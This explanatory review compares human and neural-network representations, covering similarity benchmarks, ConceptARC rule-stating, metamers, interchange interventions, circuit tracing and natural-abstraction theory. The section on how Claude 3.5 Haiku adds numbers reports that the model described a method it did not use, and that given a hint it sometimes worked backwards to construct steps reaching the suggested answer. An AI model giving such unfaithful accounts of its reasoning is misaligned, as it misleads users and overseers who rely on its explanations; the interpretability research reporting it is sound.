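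A comparison network that learned the same rules without having to discover them usually did worse. This suggests that having to pick up new rules quickly makes representations more human-like, a natural cause that people and networks could share. However, the rules came from the internal features of CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, so the training involved human concepts even though it used no human judgments.

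The improvement on ordinary tasks is harder to interpret. If human similarity structure helps a network with unfamiliar pictures, it may reflect how the world is organised and not just human habit, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the tests mostly used human categories, such as breeds of pet or types of scene, so training on human judgments could help because people also defined the correct answers. A better test would use questions whose answers don't depend on how people classify things, such as how heavy an object is or how it will move when pushed.

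### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often remap a network's features before scoring it against human judgments. Simulations by Avitan and Golan show how often the wrong model scores best after this step.

For each of their 20 vision models, they fitted a matrix that recombines the activity of the final layer to predict 4.5 million human judgments. For a layer with 1,000 units, the matrix has a million adjustable numbers. They also added enough randomness to each model's choices to make them as inconsistent as people's.

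Avitan and Golan then used one of the fitted models to generate answers to new sets of triplets, in place of the human participants. For all 20 models, including the one that generated the answers, they returned to the model's original activity and fitted a new matrix to these artificial answers. They then scored each model on pictures left out of the fitting. If the method works, the model that generated the answers should score highest. They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size, using each model to generate the answers 30 times.

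Choosing at random would identify the model that generated the data 5% of the time. The method succeeded in less than 20% of the simulations with a few thousand triplets, in less than half with 100,000, and in less than 80% even with 4.2 million. With ten more candidate models, success levelled off near 70%. The errors were also systematic, with a version of CLIP consistently the false winner. Four of the 20 models ranked, on average, worse than second on data they had produced themselves.

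A rival can predict a model's answers better than the model itself, even though the model only has to recover its original matrix. This happens partly because the answers are noisy. Even perfect knowledge of the source would predict only about 68% of them, so all the good models score nearly the same and small advantages determine which one scores highest.

The other reason is that some models start out closer to people than others. The fitting procedure penalises matrices that change a model's original geometry, meaning the pattern of distances between its responses. A model whose geometry was far from the human one had to change a great deal to imitate people, and it has to relearn all of that change from noisy answers. A rival that started closer has less to learn. Avitan and Golan found that the sources that had changed most were the hardest to identify, which fits this explanation. Sources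 whose fitted activity varied along many dimensions were also hard to identify. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values did not help.

High accuracy therefore showed that the fitting procedure could bring several quite different models close to the human pattern. Restricting the mapping made the source easier to identify but lowered prediction accuracy. In the real human data, several models came close to the limit and none was significantly better than all the others, so ranking them gives weak evidence about which network has human-like concepts. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing triplets on which the models disagree, which should separate the models better than adding more random triplets.

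### Robins, penguins and compression

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, as with robins and penguins among birds. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people's judgments in three classic experiments from the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

Shani and colleagues first grouped the items by the models' embeddings of their names. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. They then ranked the items by how close each one's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how typical each item was. The correlation was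 weak for most models, at below 0.2, and 0.38 for BERT.

This supports a match in broad categories, but it is weaker evidence that models lack typicality. The main typicality result uses embeddings from the input layer, before the network has processed anything. A model could work out later that penguins are unusual birds, without placing "penguin" far from "bird". The correlations were even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best, which makes the finding more convincing. Still, it would be more direct to ask a model to rate the items or draw inferences from them. That would also allow tests of models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which Shani and colleagues had to leave out because they had no access to the models' embeddings.

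They also argue that models compress information more than people do. Their score for a way of grouping items is

$$L = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and $\beta$ sets how much $D$ counts. A low score means a few compact groups describe the items well. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a human preference for rich meaning over efficiency.

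But the comparison almost guarantees this result, because the distances come from the models' own embeddings and the clustering method forms groups to keep those distances small. Human categories would usually score worse on this measure even if they were just as compact in the human mind. To show that people compress less, researchers would need to measure human categories with distances taken from people, such as those implied by odd-one-out choices.

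### The rule behind a correct answer

Abstraction puzzles test whether a solver can extend a concept to new cases. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC organises its puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The visual matching tests given to children and macaques require similar abstractions, but offer a choice of answers.

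A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore also asked three models to state their rules, and compared those rules with ones people had written. Given the grids as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77% of 480 puzzles, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures.

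The rules stated by models and people were less alike. Beger and colleagues found that the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours and returned the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be the right colour.

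With pictures, accuracy understated the models' grasp of the concepts, rather than overstating it as it did with numbers. Without programming tools, o3 solved fewer than 7% of the puzzles, and with them at most 29%. Yet many of the models' rules were the intended ones, and the models failed to apply them correctly, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

A stated rule may not describe how the model found its answer, but in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the answer did follow from the rule. A bigger problem for the comparison is that people saw coloured shapes while the model saw only digits. Sorting the shapes by colour number is an obvious thing to try when the colours are given as digits, but people couldn't have done it. Giving people the same grids of digits would show how many of the odd rules come from the format.

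Testing a solver on more grids can also show which rule it has, since a rule that works by luck will soon fail. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It did best on finding the centre (83%) and badly on counting (33%) and on judging whether things were the same or different (36%).

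The model may have had the right rule in more than 23% of the puzzles, because a solver that had the right rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. If the model had instead had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have got all ten right in about 1% of puzzles, not 23%. So it had apparently found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one, or none, for many others. People's scores on the same sets of ten would show how much of the shortfall is due to slips.

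Mondorf and colleagues published these results in November 2026 but tested only models with public weights. The three models that Beger and colleagues tested date from 2025. Neither study therefore shows whether the strongest current models find the intended rules.

Because Qwen3.5-27B's weights are public, however, Mondorf and colleagues could also examine how the model represented the puzzles after reading the examples. They measured how often the representations of two puzzles with the same label were closer together than those of two puzzles with different labels. Chance would give 50%. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73% for the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64% for the concept the puzzle was meant to test. In a stricter comparison that matched puzzles by appearance, the model still reached 72% for the operation, while simple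 visual features of the grids reached only 60%.

The model thus seems to apply general categories of operations across very different puzzles. It is unknown whether people use the same categories, because the 16 concepts are the designers' labels and people might also group the puzzles by operation. An odd-one-out task could settle this. People would see three solved puzzles, with one pair sharing a concept and another pair sharing an operation, and their choices would show which similarity matters more to them.

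## What do interventions show that correlations cannot?

An intervention changes one feature of the input, or one state inside the system, and keeps the rest the same. It can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for ordinary photographs and sentences. In the four-picture example, a system that detects animals and one that detects grass had identical dissimilarity matrices. Moving the dog from the grass to the road made the matrices differ.

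### Which of two features does a system use?

A photograph of an elephant shows both its shape and its skin texture, so a network that labels it correctly could be using either. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture by laying the texture of one object over the shape of another. People mostly go by the shape when they see a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. A network trained on photographs labelled the picture an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

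Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues collect many results of this kind in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They also point out that Brain-Score includes data from a later study by Geirhos and colleagues, which altered images in 17 ways, but averages each model's performance over all 17. The average hides how each alteration affects the model, which is what the alterations were designed to reveal.

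One experiment used invented figures that people and networks could classify either by overall shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features. The networks preferred the other features, even when they had previously learned to classify images by shape. This preference remained when the experimenters froze 49 of a network's 50 layers and retrained only the last. Different training histories therefore can't easily explain why people and networks relied on different features. But the frozen layers must still have carried the colour information, or the last layer could not have used it.

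Other experiments kept an object's parts but changed their arrangement. In 1996, Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to recognise simple figures made of connected lines, then altered the figures. In the relational variants, one line moved from above the line it touched to below it, or the reverse. In the pixel variants, two lines moved, which changed more of the image, but every line stayed above or below the same neighbours. Across five experiments, people often mistook the pixel variants for the original figures but rarely mistook the relational ones. Networks trained on the same figures mistook both kinds of variant for the originals, even after explicit training on such relations.

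A network that uses shape may still not use it as people do. Networks did much worse when experimenters gave silhouettes jagged outlines, which destroyed the local detail but kept the overall shape. Rearranging the parts of the silhouettes reduced the networks' performance less, whereas people had more trouble with the rearranged parts than with the jagged outlines.

Most of these networks are now old, and later evidence is mixed. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that different training images or designs can make networks rely more on shape. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) argues that such networks can learn spatial relations. But Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks' strategies have diverged further from people's as networks have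 become larger and more accurate. Baker, Cutler and colleagues, in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made 120,000 images of 3D objects with substituted textures and found that people classified them much better than networks did. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) describes a consistent texture bias in deep learning classifiers. Those classifiers are networks that label pictures, so this doesn't settle what the multimodal models behind current chatbots rely on.

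### Images that only the network recognises

An experimenter who makes an image of a cat with elephant skin must already suspect that texture matters. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that doesn't require experimenters to guess beforehand which feature matters. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response, as when two different mixtures of light look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces the same activations in a network as a natural photograph.

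The team recorded the activations $f_k(x)$ that a photograph $x$ produced at stage $k$ of a network. They then took an image of random noise, $x'$, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the difference

$$\lVert f_k(x') - f_k(x) \rVert$$

while leaving the network's weights alone. Once the activations match at stage $k$, they also match at every later stage, because the later stages receive nothing else. The network therefore gives both images the same label. If people recognised objects by the same stages, they would give both images the same label too.

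People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They easily recognised metamers made from early stages, which closely resemble the original photograph. Their accuracy fell with each later stage and ended near chance, and many of the late metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments. Five of those had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so a high rank did not prevent the decline. Accuracy fell in the same way for two speech networks, when people had to pick the spoken word from 793 options.

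Feather and colleagues did not ask whether people could tell a metamer from the photograph. People might notice a difference irrelevant to recognising objects, and a network trained only for that task should not fail the test for ignoring it.

They also tested several explanations for the failure. Networks that learned without labels did no better, nor did networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns the correct labels for images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but still harder than photographs. Resistance to adversarial images does not fully explain the improvement, because two modified versions of the same network resisted them equally well, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more often.

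If a network and a person shared a process, they would treat strange images alike as well as natural ones. A defender of the networks could object that metamers lie far outside anything either normally sees, and that the two could process photographs alike and differ only on strange images. That is possible, but the defender would then be claiming only that the network's process approximates the human one for natural images, and would have to say how close the approximation is.

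The failure seems to come largely from quirks of individual networks. When other networks could recognise a model's metamers, people usually could too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) therefore made metamers that matched several models at once, which can cancel out the quirks of each. But groups of transformers trained to resist adversarial images produced metamers that looked natural and still scored low on recognisability.

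### Stimuli on which two models disagree

A metamer of network A that network B can't recognise can also test the two against each other, because they predict different human answers. If A and B give the same label to 96% of ordinary photographs, only about 40 of 1,000 random photographs can help to choose between them. Every image can help if an experimenter instead adjusts each one until A is confident that it shows, say, a cat and B is confident that it shows a dog, then asks people what they see.

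When one model labels an image a cat and the other labels it a dog, at most one can be right, and people may see neither. The method can therefore show that both models are wrong, which a ranking can't. But it can only distinguish between the models being compared. If both rely on a shortcut that people don't use, the images on which they disagree may not reveal it.

### Choosing sentences to drive the brain

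Researchers can also use an encoding model to choose test stimuli. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences, and fitted a regression to predict the average response of the left hemisphere's language areas from GPT-2 XL's activations. They then used the regression to predict the response to about 1.8 million other sentences. They picked 250 of these with very high predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and 250 with very low ones ("suppress" sentences), and showed them to three new people.

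The drive sentences raised the response by 85.7% relative to ordinary sentences, and the suppress sentences lowered it by 97.5%. When the team tested four more people with sentences of the same kind grouped together, the increase was 12.9% and the decrease was 56.6%. The size of the effect therefore depends on the design.

This is stronger evidence than predicting responses to held-out sentences from the original collection. The regression had to predict new people's responses to unusual sentences, far beyond the range used to fit it. A model that had only learned patterns specific to the original five readers would probably have failed. Across all 1,500 sentences, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.43, and the team estimated that differences between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.62.

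The experiment shows that the choice of sentence caused the change in brain activity, but not which property of the sentence was responsible. Typical drive sentences were "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Buy sell signals remains a particular." A typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." Among the ordinary sentences, responses were stronger when a sentence was less probable according to GPT-2 XL (a correlation of −0.30 with log probability), less grammatical (−0.35) or less plausible (−0.38). A much simpler model that only detected odd sentences might therefore have selected many of the same ones. Tuckute and colleagues also found that BERT, which reads in both directions, predicted the responses well, so this kind of success probably does not depend on the particular steps that GPT-2 XL takes.

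Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, addressed this problem by turning the model's predictions into verbal hypotheses. They fitted encoding models to the brain responses of three people who each listened to 20 hours of stories. For individual voxels, they collected the phrases with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarise them, for example as "food preparation". A language model then wrote new stories with a paragraph on each theme, and the same three people read them in the scanner. Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, against an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

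Stories on specific themes also helped separate three regions that all respond to places. Stories with location names but no directions selectively activated one region, and stories about unappetising food selectively activated another. Stories about spatial positions and directions were meant to isolate the third, but they activated all three. Location names and directions usually occur together in natural speech, so passive listening might never have separated the regions.

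In vision, researchers have used networks to control neural activity at single recording sites. In a 2019 study discussed by Grujičić and Illari, Bashivan and colleagues generated artificial images for macaques. Some images drove V4 sites beyond their usual maximum activity, and others were designed to activate one site while keeping activity at the rest low. *MindPilot* (2026) uses live EEG to adjust images for human viewers, and reports responses close to a chosen target in the first half-second.

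Grujičić and Illari conclude that such work improves prediction and control but does not yet explain how the brain recognises objects. One reason is that different interventions give conflicting results about which operations belong to which area. For example, Sexton and Love fed brain activity into a network and found that even activity from early areas worked best when fed into late layers. A more basic limit is that the researchers in all these experiments change only what the person or animal sees or reads, so they don't test the steps by which the network reached its predictions.

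### Swapping a state inside the network

Experimenters can test a network's steps directly by changing one of its internal states. Deleting a state shows whether the network needs it. Replacing it with the state from another problem, called an interchange intervention, is more informative because a hypothesis about what the state means predicts a particular new answer.

Suppose a network has answered 47 × 36 and 63 × 36 correctly, and we want to know whether it rounds or uses partial products. To calculate 63 × 36 by rounding, it would work out 60 × 36 = 2,160 and add a correction of 3 × 36 = 108. With partial products, it would multiply the tens and units of 63 separately, which gives the same two numbers. Finding 2,160 in the activations for this problem therefore would not show which method the network used. To find out, the experimenter copies the state that seems to hold 2,160 into the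 network while it is working on 47 × 36.

| | 47 × 36 | 63 × 36 | 47 × 36 with 2,160 copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 1,800 − 108 = 1,692 | 2,160 + 108 = 2,268 | 2,160 − 108 = 2,052 |
| Partial products | 1,440 + 252 = 1,692 | 2,160 + 108 = 2,268 | 2,160 + 252 = 2,412 |

Neither 2,052 nor 2,412 is correct for either problem, so the network is very unlikely to give either by accident. If it answers 2,052, it has combined the borrowed state with its own correction, as rounding requires. If it still answers 1,692, the state carried information that the network didn't use.

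Causal abstraction turns this test into a formal standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. The researcher first assigns each intermediate variable $V$ of the algorithm, such as the rounded product, to some part $N_V$ of the network's activity. For every base problem $b$ and every source problem $s$, the two must then give the same answer after the same swap:

$$\text{Network}\big(b;\ N_V \leftarrow N_V(s)\big) = \text{Algorithm}\big(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

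The equation must also hold when the researcher swaps several variables at once. Real networks rarely give the predicted answer on every swap, so researchers report the percentage of swaps where they do.

This standard requires much more than matching outputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table, which stores an answer for every input, can reproduce any finite function. A table of products would answer both problems correctly, but it would contain no rounded product to copy.

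The test has a weakness that also affects encoding models. Researchers have to find the part of the network that corresponds to each variable, usually by fitting a mapping. A flexible enough mapping can do part of the calculation itself, so a network may appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't use. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple mappings and testing them on new problems. They should also check whether a rival algorithm passes the test equally often.

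Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a real example of a swap. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The researchers found activity inside the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". We would not expect this change if the model had only memorised the answer to the question about Dallas. The swap is evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step in answering this question, but it does not establish the complete algorithm.

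### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. It found two parallel paths, rather than a memorised sum or the method taught in schools. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit exactly. Together they are enough to determine the answer, because if the first path narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

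When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn a separate method for doing it. A psychologist who relied on the model's explanation would have wrongly concluded that it adds the way children are taught to.

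An interchange intervention could show which of the two methods the model uses. Suppose an experimenter copies the state for the last digit from 12 + 56 = 68 into the model while it is adding 36 and 59. If the model uses the school method, the units column would give 8 with nothing to carry, so the answer would be 88. If it uses parallel paths, the rough estimate would still be near 95, so the answer should be 98, the nearest number that ends in 8.

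The model's written explanation is sometimes right. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found an internal step that computed the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but they found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to produce steps that led to the suggested answer. A human-sounding explanation is therefore almost no evidence of a human-like process. This gap between explanation and computation does not in itself distinguish models from people, whose accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable.

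Human arithmetic is more like the two parallel paths than the school method suggests. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reviews evidence that people process tens and units separately but also respond to a number's overall size. For example, people pick the larger number faster when comparing 57 with 42 than when comparing 62 with 47. Both pairs differ by 15, but 47 has a larger units digit than 62, which seems to interfere. The paper also cites earlier findings that language models' representations of numbers show distance and size effects like those in people.

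*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a linear readout could recover the approximate size of numbers from a layer of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The typical error was 2.3% for a controlled set of numbers and 19% for numbers in scientific papers. People's sense of quantity is also approximate. But a readout shows only that the layer contains this information, and the evidence about people comes from tasks in which they compare numbers rather than add them. An adult adding 36 and 59 might carry the 1, or add 60 and subtract 1, and might use a different method on the next problem.

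It is also unclear whether other language models add as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes models as representing numbers partly as positions on circles. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving 9 steps forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9, without a carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes models as solving problems digit by digit. These accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, or different models may have learned different methods. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. In some other experiments, Anthropic had to push internal states far beyond their normal strength to change the answer, so the computation that the method misses probably matters.

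### A closer match in three dimensions

The strongest case of human-like internal processing from 2026 concerns 3D shape perception. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, published that February, tested networks that had learned from sequences of images of the same scene and information about how the viewpoint moved. A child who walks around a table gets roughly this kind of input. The networks had to pick the odd one out from images of objects, a task on which standard vision networks do considerably worse than people.

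The multi-view networks matched the accuracy of 350 people without training on the task. Separate readouts from the networks also predicted which trials people got wrong and how long they took to answer, which is better evidence of human-like processing than accuracy alone. The results also suggest that some older failures with shape came from learning on single photographs, not from something that all networks lack.

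The match is still a correlation. Almost any system would find it hard to compare two similar objects seen from very different angles, and people would be slow on these trials whatever steps they used. A closed-loop experiment could remove this confound. Researchers would choose trials that have the same object similarity and the same difference in angle, but for which the network predicts fast answers on some and slow answers on others. If new participants' response times followed these predictions, general difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

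*Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026), from the same month, also shows why such controls matter. It studied networks that learn to mark out objects in images. When people reason about physical events, they seem to treat an object's hollows as partly filled in, and the networks developed coarse outlines with a similar effect. Midway through training, the networks matched human judgments most closely. But simple geometric operations on the objects' true outlines matched those judgments equally well. Coarse outlines could therefore arise through learning, but the networks' fit to human judgments doesn't show that people form them in the same way.

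### The missing half of the experiment

An experimenter can copy an intermediate value such as 2,160 into a network, but not into a person's brain. Feather and colleagues had to test metamers by asking people what they saw, because they couldn't observe the corresponding brain states in detail. Claims that a network and a person share a step therefore usually rest on both an intervention on the network and an inference from human behaviour.

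The interventions possible in people are coarse. *Network Controllability in the IFG Relates to Controlled Language Variability* (2017) describes magnetic stimulation of a frontal language area between two rounds of word tasks. The effect on performance depended on how that area was connected to the rest of the person's brain. Such stimulation can show that an area contributes to choosing words, but it alters the activity of a whole patch of cortex and cannot replace one word with another.

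Animal experiments come closer. Ku and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which experimenters created a false memory in mice. They labelled the brain cells that were active while a mouse was in one room, then used light to reactivate those cells while the mouse received a shock in another. The mouse later froze in the first room, although it had never been shocked there. This resembles an interchange intervention, because activity from one situation changed what the animal learned in another. But mice can't do tasks such as multiplication, and the method requires genetically modifying their brain cells.

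With people, experimenters can sometimes use the input to supply a false intermediate result. Suppose volunteers memorise a list of products that includes a false one, 50 × 36 = 1,900, and later have to work out 47 × 36. Someone who rounds 47 up to 50 and trusts the list should answer 1,792, while someone who uses partial products should still answer 1,692. But the list might lead people to round when they normally wouldn't. The experimenters could check by timing the same people on other problems before showing them the list. Those who already round should be quicker at 49 × 36 than at 46 × 36.

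## Do networks and people converge on the same abstractions because the world has them?

A network and a person might have similar concepts because the world makes some concepts much more useful than others. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that this is true for learners in general, including humans. If the hypothesis is true, networks and people should share many concepts, even when the networks aren't trained on human data. They might still use different steps to process information.

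### Three claims in one hypothesis

John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, starts from how people usually abstract. They take a chunk of the world and keep only the information that matters far from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds almost entirely to the gear's angle of rotation. The hypothesis combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

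The first claim is that the world compresses well, meaning that a few numbers usually suffice to predict a system's distant effects. Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. Researchers could test this by simulating systems and counting how many numbers they need for such predictions. The claim would gain support if that number stayed small as the systems grew, rather than growing with them. Some useful summaries are long, however. The DNA sequence common to a species of tree predicts a lot about trees of that species elsewhere, but it is too long for anyone to hold in mind.

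The second claim is that human concepts are these summaries. To test it, researchers have to work out the summaries without looking at human words, and then compare them with human concepts. "Tree" would probably pass this test, but "weed" might not, because whether a plant is a weed depends partly on what the gardener wants. A reader commenting on the essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objects that this kind of theory starts with "dogs are things" and works backwards. Thermodynamics, by contrast, started from the observation that heat moves things and eventually arrived at entropy. This is a good objection, because if a theory was built to fit human concepts, it can't count finding them as a success.

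The third claim is that many kinds of learner find the same summaries. We would have evidence for it if learners with different designs, senses and data arrived at the same summaries, and evidence against it if learners predicted equally well using different ones. Agreement between two networks is relevant only to this claim, because both networks could have a concept that people lack.

### What survives at a distance

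Collisions in a gas quickly scramble the positions of individual molecules, but if the container is sealed and insulated, the total energy stays the same. Someone who measures the gas later can therefore learn its earlier energy but almost nothing about where each molecule was. Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this to any chain in which each link depends only on the one before. Information about the start can't increase from one link to the next, and far along the chain the losses must shrink towards zero. Whatever information remains there is carried by quantities that pass from link to link unchanged.

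A learner that observes only the far end of a chain can learn nothing about the start except what reaches the far end, whatever the learner's design. This is the main theoretical reason to expect different learners to converge on the same abstractions.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of this theorem and a related one, and criticised the research programme behind them. One gap is that the theorem doesn't limit how many quantities are conserved. A chain could conserve a million independent numbers, and the theorem would then provide no useful compression. They also worried that the project still lacked major empirical tests after several years. Wentworth largely accepted the point about missing theory. He had assumed from examples in physics that conserved quantities would be few, and he agreed that this is arguably false in general. He defended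 using informal sketches for the parts of the theory where nobody yet knows the right definitions.

### Two thousand flips of one coin

More recent theory provides some of those definitions. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another learner's. Their answer uses two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$ and two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

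- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$ for each part, which means that at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ remain after seeing that part.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in a distant one.

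Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, and every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. The two batches are the two parts. Three possible summaries meet the conditions to different degrees.

| Summary | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately, usually to within 3 percentage points |
| The more common side in the first batch | No | Yes, about 98% of the time from the second batch |
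| The full record of the first batch | Yes | Only from the first batch |

If we don't know the coin's bias, 700 heads in the first batch lead us to expect about 700 in the second, but if we already know that the bias is 0.7, the first batch adds nothing to our prediction. Knowing only that heads were more common is not enough, because 900 heads in one batch would still lead us to expect about 900 in the other. The bias is the best of the three candidates, although we can only estimate it from each batch. The estimate would be poor if each batch were a single flip.

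Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. In the coin example, the two batches of flips share information only through the coin's bias. Each batch reveals which side is more common, so the bias must reveal it too, except when the coin is so close to fair that either side could come out ahead. Seeing the second batch reduces the average uncertainty about which side is more common in the first from 1 bit to about 0.06 bits.

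The second theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the observations, divide them into the same parts, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" follows from the last row of the table, because Bob might use the full record of either batch as his latent. Alice's latent is sure to be a function of either record alone only if each batch reveals it, which is the redundancy condition. Both theorems hold approximately when the conditions are slightly violated.

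### From the theorems to real concepts

People and networks don't make the same predictions about everything, as altered pictures of pandas show. They may also divide the world into different parts. Even if they agree on the predictions and the parts, a natural latent may not exist. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts obey an exact constraint and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

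"Dog" may not be such a case. You can tell that an animal is a dog from a paw, a bark or a strand of hair alone, so redundancy is plausible. But knowing that it is a dog doesn't make its parts independent, because a tiny paw still predicts a tiny skull. A latent that satisfied mediation would have to include size, breed and perhaps much more. The theory might therefore identify something more specific than the everyday concept, or different concepts for different choices of parts.

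The guarantee also covers only shared information, not shared distances or processing steps. If Bob stores the full record of 1,000 flips, Alice's estimate of the bias can be computed from that record, but Bob may never have computed it.

The 2025 definitions partly address the complaint about precision, but not the one about empirical tests. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the problem, and lists other formal approaches, including Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation".

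### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) draws on experiments with real networks to propose a better-known version of the third claim, that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same events.

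Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations to each other, while the weaker models differed more. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that the language model placed nearest to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures.

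Language models that were better at predicting text generally shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, which means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a poor match or a strong one obscured by noise.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them, which is the contravariance principle again. Larger networks can get closer to the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen as they get larger.

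They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. In this world, a learner sees which observations occur close together in time, and adjusts its representation $f$ until, for any two observations $a$ and $b$,

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

The left side is the similarity of the two representations, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes, and appear together in 5%. That is five times as often as they would by chance, so the logarithm is about 1.6. For two unrelated things it would be 0. If each event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, these frequencies are the same for pictures and captions. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions will then end up with the same similarities.

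Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. But longer captions brought language models closer to vision models, as their argument implies.

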